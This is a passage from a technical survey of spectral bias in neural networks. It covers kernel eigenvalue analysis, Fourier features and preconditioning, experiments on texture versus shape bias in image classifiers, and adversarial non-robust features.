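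Images have far more inputs than any frequency of interest, so the opposite case, where d is much larger than k, matters more. The paper's bound for this case is of order $d^{\,1-k}$, which is too large by a factor of d. The eigenvalues of all independent harmonics sum to κ(0) = 3/2, and there are roughly $d^k/k!$ independent harmonics of degree k, so the eigenvalue for degree k can be at most about $1.5\,k!/d^k$. Expanding the kernel in powers of cos φ gives eigenvalues of 3/(4d) for degree 1 and close to 2/(πd²) for degree 2. The extra factor of d is the same for every degree, so the error doesn't change the order in which frequencies are learned.

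With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, these values mean that a quadratic function takes about 900 times as long to learn as a linear one, and a function of degree 4 takes about 380 million times as long. The amount of data is also a limit, because there are 307,719 independent harmonics of degree 2 in 784 dimensions, and MNIST's 60,000 training images are too few to determine that many unknowns.

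All 784 linear functions, however, share a single eigenvalue, so a network trained on evenly spread data would learn a detector for the finest checkerboard exactly as fast as one for overall brightness. Spatial frequency affects the kernel's ranking only if the data vary more along some pixel patterns than others, as photographs do.

Cao and colleagues tested this order of learning on a network with 4,096 hidden units, using plain gradient descent and 1,000 training points on a sphere in ten dimensions. The target function was a sum of polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 4, each along its own random direction. The error in degree 1 vanished first, then degree 2, then degree 4, even when the higher degrees were stronger. On a logarithmic scale, the errors fell in nearly straight lines, as expected from the exponential formula.

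The main theorem applies even to networks too narrow to fit the data completely. A fairly narrow network still learns the patterns with large eigenvalues at the predicted rate, whatever else the target contains, and a wider one can learn more patterns.

### Uneven data

Real data cluster. When the density p varies around the circle, the sine waves stop being exact eigenfunctions, but for fast waves a short calculation shows what replaces them. An eigenfunction v of the kernel with biases satisfies

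$$\int \kappa(\varphi-\varphi')\,p(\varphi')\,v(\varphi')\,d\varphi'=\lambda\,v(\varphi)$$

Differentiating twice turns the crease in κ into a spike, which picks out the value of pv at φ. For fast waves the spike outweighs everything else:

$$\lambda\,v''(\varphi)\approx-\frac2\pi\,p(\varphi)\,v(\varphi)$$

This is the equation of a wave whose frequency k changes from place to place, with $k^2=2p(\varphi)/(\pi\lambda)$. The time to learn a wave is thus proportional to k²/p, where k is its local frequency and p is the local density of training examples. Where the examples are three times as dense, the network learns a wave of the same frequency in a third of the time, or one of about 1.7 times the frequency in the same number of steps.

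Basri and colleagues rigorously analysed non-uniform one-dimensional data in 2020. Dolean's *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) summarises their two papers as proving that learning rates fall polynomially with frequency for uniform data, or worse for non-uniform data. That fits the calculation, since the time grows without limit where p approaches zero.

Cao and colleagues tested three uneven distributions of points on the sphere. One placed three quarters of the points in one half of the sphere, and the other two used stretched and off-centre Gaussian clouds. Networks still learned lower degrees first in all three cases, so moderate unevenness does not reverse the order, at least in ten dimensions. But photographs are much further from uniform than any of these distributions.

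### Which weights train, and the shape of the unit

The exponent also depends on which weights training can change. The gradient with respect to an output weight is the ReLU, which has a kink, so its spectrum falls as 1/k². The gradient with respect to a first-layer bias is a step, whose spectrum falls only as 1/k. The kernel multiplies two gradients, so output weights contribute eigenvalues of order 1/k⁴ and first-layer weights contribute eigenvalues of order 1/k². If only the output weights train, frequency 10 takes about 10,000 times as long to learn as frequency 1, compared with about 100 times as long when the first-layer weights train too.

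Macià and Nakamura (2026), in *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases*, offer an explanation for the fourth power. They place a ReLU at every point of a line and train only the output weights. The second derivative of a ReLU is a single spike, so the weights that reproduce a target f are exactly its second derivative, f″. For a wave of frequency k, these weights must grow to k² times the size needed at frequency 1. Each step also moves them less, because the ReLU's spectrum shrinks the gradient by a factor of k², and multiplying the two factors gives k⁴.

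They also proved that the error goes to zero for any target of finite variance, without requiring random initialization. But because the eigenvalues approach zero, no single exponential rate applies to the whole error, and the rates they guarantee are faster for smoother targets. If the target f has a jump, the output still converges but the weights do not, because f″ is not an ordinary function.

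Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, proved without assuming that n is large that the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as n⁴ for n evenly spaced ReLUs. They then replaced the ReLU with a "hat", which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. If the hats narrow in proportion to their spacing, the ratio stays bounded however many there are, so the theory predicts no bias.

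Their first experiment fitted sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x with 8,000 hidden units. The tanh and ReLU networks learned the three waves in order, but the hat network did not. However, the hat network's initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.8, against 0.1 for the other two, and large initial weights can weaken the bias on their own. The experiment therefore shows that a network can lack the bias, but not how much of the difference came from the hat. The theorem is better evidence, though even there the narrowing matters as much as the shape. Macià and Nakamura propose the activation function $e^{-|x|}$, which is also localised. Its width is fixed, and its crease makes its spectrum fall as 1/k², like that of a ReLU.

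Dolean got a similar effect in November 2026 while keeping the ReLU. The method divides the line into overlapping windows and multiplies each ReLU by a weight that is zero outside its window. With 64 ordinary ReLUs and a target made of ten sine waves, the slowest wave took 190,000 times as long as the fastest to reach 90% of its final strength. Windows reduced this ratio to 4.5 at the same model size, and it stayed between 2.8 and 6.6 across five targets. The ratio doesn't grow with the number of windows, but it does grow with the number of ReLUs inside each one.

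### Changing the inputs

A programmer can also change the network's input instead of the network itself. The position x is replaced with sines and cosines of x at several frequencies, known as Fourier features. Tancik and colleagues popularized the method in 2020, and it has since become standard for networks that store an image or solve a physical equation.

The circle shows how it works. Replace x, between 0 and 1, with the pair (cos 2πBx, sin 2πBx). The input now runs around the circle B times as x goes from 0 to 1, so a wave with one cycle around the circle has B cycles in x. The network still prefers slow waves on the circle, but with B = 10 the slowest of these has frequency 10 in x. With several such pairs of strengths $a_j$ and frequencies $B_j$, the inner product of two inputs is

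$$\sum_j a_j^2\cos\big(2\pi B_j(x-x')\big)$$

The kernel depends only on the difference x − x′. For data spread evenly over whole cycles, its eigenfunctions are still sine waves, and the choice of $a_j$ and $B_j$ determines which of them have large eigenvalues.

The method needs an input with few coordinates, such as a position in a picture, but an image classifier receives all the pixel values at once.

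### Changing the loss or the optimiser

Dolean found that the windows fail and even reverse the order when the loss compares derivatives instead of values, as in solving the Poisson equation. For ordinary ReLUs the spread was only 2.23, with both the lowest and the highest frequencies slow. Adding windows raised the spread to 11.0 and made the lowest frequency the slowest of the ten.

The reversal occurs because, with one ReLU per window and away from the ends of the line, the matrix that governs training is a multiple of the one the Jacobi method uses. Its eigenvalues are proportional to 1 − cos ζ, where ζ runs from 0 for the lowest-frequency wave to π for the highest. With a suitable learning rate, each step multiplies a wave's error by cos ζ, as in the Jacobi method. A network can therefore reduce errors in the same pattern as a classical solver, although gradient descent is the training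 method with or without the reversal.

Preconditioning is the remedy for the derivative loss. It multiplies the gradient by a matrix that speeds up the patterns learned slowly. In Dolean's test, this reduced the spread from 11.0 to 4.36, but for a target with stronger high-frequency waves, it reduced the spread only from 10.9 to 10.6.

General-purpose versions exist too. Jiang and colleagues worked out what two of them do to the rates. The Gauss–Newton method estimates the curvature of the loss and divides it out, while the Levenberg–Marquardt method adds a damping constant μ to keep the division stable. In the kernel setting the rates become

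$$\text{gradient descent: }\lambda_k\qquad\text{Levenberg–Marquardt: }\frac{\lambda_k}{\mu+\lambda_k}\qquad\text{Gauss–Newton: }1$$

with the proviso that Gauss–Newton ignores patterns whose eigenvalue is below a numerical cutoff. If the eigenvalues run from 1 down to 0.0001, gradient descent needs 10,000 times as long for the slowest pattern as for the fastest. Levenberg–Marquardt with μ = 0.0001 needs only twice as long. When Jiang and colleagues fitted three sine waves with a network of 80 hidden units, Gauss–Newton reduced the first ten frequencies at nearly the same exponential rate.

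Adam, the optimiser used in many tests of spectral bias, acts as a mild preconditioner. Dolean warns against using it to measure the bias because it changes how fast the network learns each frequency. Rahaman and colleagues used Adam for their sine waves, so their experiment establishes the order in which frequencies are learned but provides little evidence about the exponent relating learning speed to frequency.

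### Slow to learn, or impossible to represent

A frequency that is missing from a network's output may be one that the network is still learning or one that it can never produce. In October 2026, Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, separated the two for models that add up a fixed set of functions and train only the coefficients. For each frequency, the direct pull of training on the error is a product:

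$$\text{pull}_k=\text{capacity}_k\times\text{speed}_k$$

Capacity is the share of a wave's variance that the functions can reproduce, from 0 to 1. Speed is the average eigenvalue over that reproducible part.

They proved that if the functions' spectra fall faster than the target's, the model's output at very high frequencies stays negligible relative to the target throughout training and at its end. In a plot this looks like spectral bias, but the model may already have learned everything it can. Dolean's comparison has this problem to a small degree. The 64 ordinary ReLUs were slow to learn the tenth frequency, but they also lacked the capacity to reach more than 58% of the target's strength there.

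To compare learning times fairly, Wang and Gu measure the error relative to the best the model can do. They found sufficient conditions for one frequency to be learned before another. For example, the first frequency is guaranteed to reach a 90% reduction in error before the second if the second's speed is below about a third of the first's. The first's speed is taken as a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to small eigenvalues. These conditions apply when each wave is learned in a separate training run. Two waves in the same run interfere, and a large difference in their strengths can change the order.

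Gradient descent does not by itself learn low frequencies first. Wang and Gu show this with a model built from sine and cosine waves of equal strength. Every eigenvalue is the same, so with their learning rate every frequency's error shrinks by 1% per step, and the computed curves were flat to machine precision. Low frequencies come first only when the functions that the model adds up favour them, as ReLUs do because of their creases.

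### Networks whose features change

The most serious objection to this explanation is that it assumes a fixed kernel. In this setting, which researchers call the lazy regime, a network is a linear model on random features fixed at initialization. Practical image classifiers learn new features during training, and many people think that is why they work so well. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their results share this limitation.

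With very small steps, the equation for the residual still holds exactly for any network trained on squared error, provided K is the kernel at that moment. At each instant, the network therefore reduces error fastest along the leading eigenvectors of its current kernel. The theory does not predict how those eigenvectors change during training.

The difference between a fixed kernel and a network that learns its first-layer weights matters most for high-dimensional inputs. Suppose a label depends on only one direction in a 784-dimensional input, but varies rapidly along it. Learning with a fixed kernel means picking out this function from all the polynomials in 784 variables, which explains the factor of hundreds of millions for degree 4. If a network can turn its first-layer weights towards the right direction, the problem becomes closer to one with a single input. The kernel's exponents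 for images are therefore best read as describing early training or extremely wide networks.

Theorems beyond the lazy regime are less informative. The 2019 theorems of Luo, Ma and colleagues on deep networks allow features to change and limit the share of high frequencies in each change of the loss or the output. Wang and Gu point out that this is not the same as bounding the time a given frequency takes to reach a given error. Wang and Gu also list work by Zhang and colleagues that proves minimum learning times for a shallow ReLU network beyond the linear case, assuming fixed input weights and conditions on how training starts.

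Dolean repeated the ten-wave test, this time training every slope, threshold and output weight. The network with windows learned all ten waves within 4,250 steps and reached a mean squared error of 0.0064. The ordinary network learned only the slowest wave in the same number of steps, with an error of 4.32 against a target variance of 5. The kernel changed during these runs, so the theory no longer applied, but the bias was at least as strong as before. This was one small problem with a single input, so turning the weights towards a useful direction couldn't help.

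Jiang and colleagues used grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later, to study what happens around the end of the lazy phase. Scaling up the initial weights or the output prolongs both the lazy phase and this delay. The Levenberg–Marquardt method greatly shortened the delay on MNIST, modular addition and a polynomial task, which supports the idea that patterns learned slowly in the lazy phase cause much of it.

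The methods that evened out the rates did worse on unseen data in two experiments. On MNIST, Levenberg–Marquardt ended with lower test accuracy than the ordinary optimisers. On modular arithmetic, a small transformer trained with a version of Gauss–Newton stalled at 45% on validation data, while Adam reached 100%. One explanation is that a network that fits fast patterns as readily as slow ones loses a helpful preference. Jiang and colleagues favour another, that these methods keep the network close to its initial linear model and so prevent it from building better features. In support of this, 20,000 steps of AdamW, a variant of Adam, restored the accuracy on MNIST after 2,000 steps of Levenberg–Marquardt. Jiang and colleagues call convergence in the feature-building regime "a largely open question".

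## 2018–2026: the dispute over texture and shape

Kernel theory ranks functions by how fast a network learns them. It does not predict which parts of a photograph the trained classifier will depend on, so researchers altered photographs and measured how accuracy changed.

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked why classifiers can do well on new photographs yet fail on adversarial ones. They suspected that training and test photographs share superficial statistics, which a network can learn without learning anything about objects. To test this, they changed the statistics of CIFAR-10 in two ways that left the objects recognisable. A low-pass filter kept waves up to 11 cycles per image, out of a maximum of 16 from side to side in a 32-pixel image. This filter removes about 15% of the variance in an ideal 1/f² image. A random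 filter deleted about a tenth of all waves, the same ones from every image. They trained a 200-layer convolutional network on the original images and on each filtered version, then tested each trained network on all three.

| Training images | Error on unfiltered images | Error on low-pass images | Error on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
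| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on ordinary photographs made more than four times as many errors once the fine detail was removed. A network that had never seen this detail did almost as well on ordinary photographs as the first, so the detail was useful but hardly necessary. The gap between the best and worst test sets was 20 percentage points with 92 layers and 18 with 200, so extra depth made little difference. On photographs of house numbers, a much harsher filter, with a cutoff of 4.25 cycles, raised the error only from 1.9% to 8.3%.

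Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network anything about objects. They showed example images as evidence that people could still recognise the contents, but did not measure this. Filtering also adds ripples and other artefacts, which may cause some of the errors.

### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed that classifiers mainly use texture. At the time, many researchers assumed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested the two ideas against each other with "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

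Texture meant a region whose statistics are the same everywhere. By this definition, one bottle is an object, but a shelf crowded with bottles is a texture. Shape meant all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

A method called style transfer made the images. It adjusts the pixels until a convolutional network's responses match those to one photograph in their layout and those to another in their "style". The style is a table of how strongly pairs of filters respond together:

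$$G_{ij}=\sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

where $F_i(p)$ is the response of filter i at position p. Summing over positions discards where anything was, which is why the table describes texture. The group used 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures from 16 everyday classes, all of which four standard networks had classified correctly. From these they made 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class, and left out the 80 whose two classes matched.

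Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The shape bias counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

Shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that became the one usually tested in this debate. Three older networks, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, scored 17.2%, 31.2% and 42.9%. Another ten people still showed a substantial shape bias even when told to ignore the shapes and report the textures.

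The preference depends on the training images. The group gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. This network had a shape bias of 81%. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses, was 82.6% on ordinary photographs. The network trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4% on the stylised ones.

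Stylised training made the network more resistant to noise and most other distortions tested, but less resistant to blur. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, its average error score was 77.3, against 76.7 for the ordinary network, and its score for defocus was 88.8 against 74.7. Training on both stylised and ordinary images lowered the average to 69.3. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings added too much high-frequency content and that the network relied on sharp edges. A classifier can evidently favour shape and still depend heavily on high spatial frequencies.

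### Classifying from small patches

A network has little reason to learn whole shapes if small pieces of a photograph are enough. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how far small pieces suffice with a modified ResNet-50 called BagNet. They replaced most of its 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, so that no unit could see more than a small square patch. The score for class c is then an average over all P patches:

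$$\ell_c(x)=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathbf w_c\cdot g(x_p)$$

Here $g$ turns a patch $x_p$ into a list of 2,048 features, and $\mathbf w_c$ holds the weights for the class. The positions of the patches don't affect the score, so an image of five loose wheels would score higher for the bicycle class than an image of a bicycle.

In images 224 pixels wide, top-5 accuracy was 80.5% with patches 17 pixels wide, about the level of AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for 9-pixel patches and 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Patch size also limits which spatial frequencies the network can use. A wave must have at least 7 cycles per image to complete one cycle inside a 33-pixel patch, and 25 to complete one inside a 9-pixel patch. Within a patch, lower-frequency waves appear only as an even shade or a gentle gradient.

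Ordinary networks behave like BagNets to varying degrees. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with a texture-synthesis method that keeps local statistics but destroys the layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Covering two parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart affected VGG-16 almost as if each part counted separately. Deeper networks combined information from distant parts more, and the scrambling method does not work for them.

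The most informative patches frequently showed parts of objects, although these results are often cited as evidence that networks rely on texture. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, and often mistook typewriter keys for evidence of a handheld computer. They recognised the tench, a fish that anglers hold up for the camera, by human fingers against a greenish background. A beak is a local feature, but it isn't a texture as Geirhos and colleagues define it.

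### Where the preference comes from

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 directly on ambiguous images, using either the shape or the texture as the label. One set showed large letters built from small copies of another letter, so the two tasks differed only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it from fewer examples.

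Data augmentation, which alters training images to add variety, had the largest effect. Standard training enlarges random crops that may cover as little as 8% of the photograph. Such a crop often cuts off much of the outline but keeps the texture. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

In networks trained on random crops, adding colour distortion, blur and noise raised shape bias from 19.5% to 36.1%. Blur and white noise both make fine detail a less reliable guide to the label. Requiring crops to cover at least 64% of the image raised shape bias to 48.7%, and stronger augmentation with longer training raised it to 62.2%. Over the same changes, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

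The training objective and the architecture had smaller effects. SimCLR, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same image without using labels, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. Training with labels and the same alterations gave 40.4%, so the improvement came from the alterations. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention, which mixes values as a transformer does but only among nearby positions, lowered shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%.

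Networks that classify images by texture still carry information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze an ImageNet-trained AlexNet and fitted a simple classifier to the output of its last convolutional layer. The classifier identified the shape of cue-conflict images 77.9% of the time and their texture 65.6%. In ResNet-50, texture was easier to recover (80.9%) than shape (66.2%). In both networks, shape became harder to recover in the layers just before the output.

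### Transformers and models that use language

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reported that vision transformers have a higher shape bias than traditional convolutional networks. Attention may not be the cause, although it lets a transformer combine distant patches from the first layer. An earlier network with local attention had shown no gain in shape bias, and transformers are usually trained on more data with heavier augmentation.

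A much larger comparison also found that architecture mattered less than data. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested 50 people and 1,038 models on objects with fragmented contours. Most models did far worse than people. Accuracy correlated at 0.81 with the size of a model's training set and at 0.33 with the computation it used per image. Networks that the group trained to join up contours acquired a higher shape bias than networks trained specifically for shape.

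Vision-language models, which pass the output of an image network to a language model, fall between ordinary classifiers and people in shape bias. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8% when models chose from a list of classes. Many of these models used the image network from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions and has a shape bias of about 60% on its own. Rewording the question moved a model's shape bias to as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Since the pixels and weights stayed the same, the score partly reflects which cue a model reports when both shape and texture are available to it.

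### Objections to the cue-conflict test

The shape bias score is a ratio, so it can rise because a network gets worse at recognising texture. In one of Hermann and colleagues' comparisons, a ResNet-50 that first learned to tell which way up a photograph was had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for ordinary training. Most of the difference came from texture, which it identified in 29.8% of images instead of 48.2%. It identified shape only slightly more often (14.2% of images against 13.5%).

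Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, generalize this objection and add others. Style transfer does not control how strongly each cue appears, and the texture cue also carries some shape information. In their study of 88 people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in cue-conflict images but only 0.29 for the textures. Restricting the answers to a few classes also inflates the networks' accuracy. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, their average accuracy fell from 20% to 4% for shape and from 30% to 21% for texture.

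Their replacement test gives shape and texture separate scores, based on how high the network ranks the correct class among all its classes. It uses clearer images, on which convolutional networks averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture. But the shapes come from classes such as clocks and hourglasses, while the textures come from other classes, such as strawberries and brain coral, so the choice of classes may account for some of the difference between the two scores.

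Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, had already raised three objections to the original experiment:

- The texture images also carried colour and local shape, so a "texture" answer might depend on either.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence across positions therefore received more evidence for the texture class.
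- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the second objection. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' preference for texture weakened. People still favoured shape, but they used the same kind of response screen, so this control does not answer the third objection.

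### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also argue that preferring a cue is different from relying on it. When two cues conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous one, yet still classify images accurately when that cue is missing. They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

The study used 800 images, 50 from each of 16 classes, and 20 participants, who chose a written class name or clicked "not clear". Cutting each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupted global shape, and a 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape as well. A bilateral filter reduced texture. It averages nearby pixels but gives little weight to those that differ greatly in brightness or colour, so it smooths surfaces and mostly preserves strong edges. Converting the images to greyscale removed colour. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy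 on the original images.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

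The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture but almost three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. Modern training, with stronger augmentation and more passes through the data, more than doubled the share of accuracy the same architecture kept without local shape and brought it level with the vision transformer. This result agrees with Hermann and colleagues' emphasis on training.

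The balance also varies between fields. Smoothing the images reduced performance much more for ResNet-50s that the group trained on aerial photographs, and those trained on medical images often depended on colour.

### How far the suppression experiment goes

The two main treatments differed in strength. By the group's own measures, the bilateral filter left 49% of the high-frequency energy and 55% of the local variance, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 15% to 21% of the edge structure. So a network that loses more performance under the shuffle doesn't necessarily depend more on the cue the shuffle disrupts.

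The 49% is also hard to interpret because the measure counts everything beyond a radius of 11 in the spectrum as high-frequency. In an ideal 1/f² image of 224 pixels, almost half of the variance lies beyond 11 cycles, so an average over this range could result from a near-total loss of the finest detail or a modest loss across the whole range.

The choice of images also matters. The group mostly took photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, adding others by hand where there were too few, and confidence has to drop further before such classifications become wrong. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy when smoothing removed texture and 24% when shuffling removed local shape. The 38% loss from smoothing was nearly twice that in the main experiment. Part of the increase may come from the harder task, since telling apart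 similar breeds of dog probably requires more surface detail than telling a dog from a truck. Shuffling still reduced accuracy more than smoothing in 88% of the classes.

Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the group drew the same lines on unshuffled images. With a 4 by 4 grid, the basic ResNet-50 scored 81% with the lines alone and 55% after shuffling. With an 8 by 8 grid, the figures were 54% and 7%. The lines lower the score considerably, but shuffling lowers it more.

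The scoring rule also affects the comparison with people. The group accepted a network's answer only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5. Accepting the most probable class instead raised the basic ResNet-50's score without local shape from 28% to 36%. It raised ConvNeXtV2's from 65% to 75%, which is about the same as people's.

The result conflicts with the BagNet findings less than it seems to. The pieces in a 6 by 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches lie entirely inside one piece. Shuffling would break up nearly all the patches that a 33-pixel BagNet uses, even though that network ignores layout by design. We would expect any classifier that relies on local details a few dozen pixels wide to lose much of its accuracy after shuffling.

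Much of the disagreement is about what to call small details such as the contours of an eye or a beak. Burgert and colleagues count them as local shape. In the cue-conflict images, such fragments came with the texture and counted towards the texture class. Both experiments suggest that a ResNet-50 with basic training uses small details far more than whole outlines. The claim that it barely needs texture depends on a mild filter and easy images.

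### Texture and high frequency

Many papers treat texture as another name for high spatial frequency. A pattern of sharp black and white stripes shows why this is wrong. With n pairs of stripes across the image, its brightness at position z, from 0 at one side to 1 at the other, is

$$s(z)=\frac4\pi\left(\sin 2\pi nz+\frac13\sin 6\pi nz+\frac15\sin 10\pi nz+\cdots\right)$$

on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. The first wave has 81% of the variance. If n is 10, a low-pass filter with a cutoff of 20 cycles keeps this wave and removes all the others. The stripes remain as a coarse texture, but every edge is blurred. The filter has removed edges and kept texture, the reverse of what people usually expect low-pass filtering to do.

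A sharp edge contains waves of every frequency, with power that falls as 1/f² in the direction perpendicular to the edge. The edge is sharp because these waves line up at one place. Fine grain can have as much power at the same frequencies, but its waves do not line up. The difference is in the phases, so neither a power spectrum nor a frequency filter can separate an outline from grain. The bilateral filter can partly separate them because it responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also makes it a poor test of a network's dependence on frequency.

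Jo and Bengio's low-pass filter raised a network's error to 23%, but it removed both fine texture and the sharpness of outlines, so Fourier experiments like this one cannot show which loss caused the errors. Later studies relate shape bias more directly to spatial frequency, by measuring the width of the frequency band a classifier uses and by blurring images at test time.

In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) describe a case where images with relatively more high-frequency power made a network less inclined to follow texture. The images came from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so emphasise edges. The power spectrum of these images falls with an exponent of 1.48, compared with 2.46 for the ImageNet photographs. With those exponents, the highest of six octaves would have about six times the variance of the lowest in the event images, but about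 a fifth in the photographs.

Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 to classify ordinary photographs and to imitate a network trained on the event images. Its answers on the cue-conflict test shifted towards shape, and it became more resistant to high-frequency noise, but its accuracy on clean photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. They explain this as a shift from unstructured fine texture to edges. They accept Burgert and colleagues' distinction and describe the cue-conflict result as a change in preference, not as proof that the network relies less on texture.

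## 2019–2020: predictive image detail that people cannot see

In 2019 three groups reported that classifiers learn from patterns that people cannot see, as well as from visible textures such as elephant skin on a picture of a cat. They found that the invisible patterns predict the label even on new photographs. One group found the patterns by studying adversarial perturbations, without reference to frequency, and the other two by filtering images.

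### Useful features that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations alter patterns that really predict the label. Many researchers had treated the perturbations as a sign of flaws in the network, such as overfitting to a limited training set.

Their definitions cover two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst change δ in an allowed set Δ:

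$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb E\big[y f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\qquad\text{robust: }\ \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature correlates positively with the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can make the correlation negative.

The checkerboard detector described earlier could be such a feature. Suppose its output averaged +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. Changing every pixel of a 224-pixel image by 8/255 can move the output by 7.0, so an attacker can lower the average for dogs to −6 and raise the average for cats to +6. Ordinary training does not penalize reliance on this feature, but adversarial training does, because it computes the loss on images after the attack.

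The group also solved a simplified case exactly, in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of points centred at +μ or −μ. If the coordinates are independent, the most accurate classifier gives coordinate i the weight $\mu_i/\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation within a class. For example, a strong coordinate might have class averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a faint one has averages of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The faint coordinate separates the classes better, because its averages lie two standard deviations from zero instead of one. It gets a weight of 40, and the strong coordinate gets a weight of 1. The classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but only 9% if an attacker may move each point by a distance of 0.2.

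In this model adversarial training leaves the averages alone but replaces each variance with a larger one:

$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

Here λ shrinks as the attacker's limit grows. With λ = 10, the weights become 0.84 for the strong coordinate and 0.85 for the faint one. Accuracy under the same attack rises to 79%, but ordinary accuracy falls to 86% because the classifier has largely stopped relying on the more predictive coordinate.

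### Datasets rebuilt from one network's features

To find out whether real photographs contain both kinds of feature, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set. They began with a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training with an l2 bound of 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, that is a change of about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255. Let g(x) be the list of numbers that this network computes just before its final layer. For each training image x, the group took an unrelated image from the dataset and adjusted its pixels for 1,000 steps to minimise

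$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

The group gave the resulting image $x_r$ the label of x. It contains whatever the robust network uses to recognise x, while anything left over from the unrelated image has no connection with the label. The group called these images the robust dataset. They made a non-robust dataset in the same way, with an ordinary ResNet-50 in place of the robust network. The non-robust images mostly look like the unrelated starting images, so their labels seem wrong to a person.

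They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each dataset and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack, bound 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

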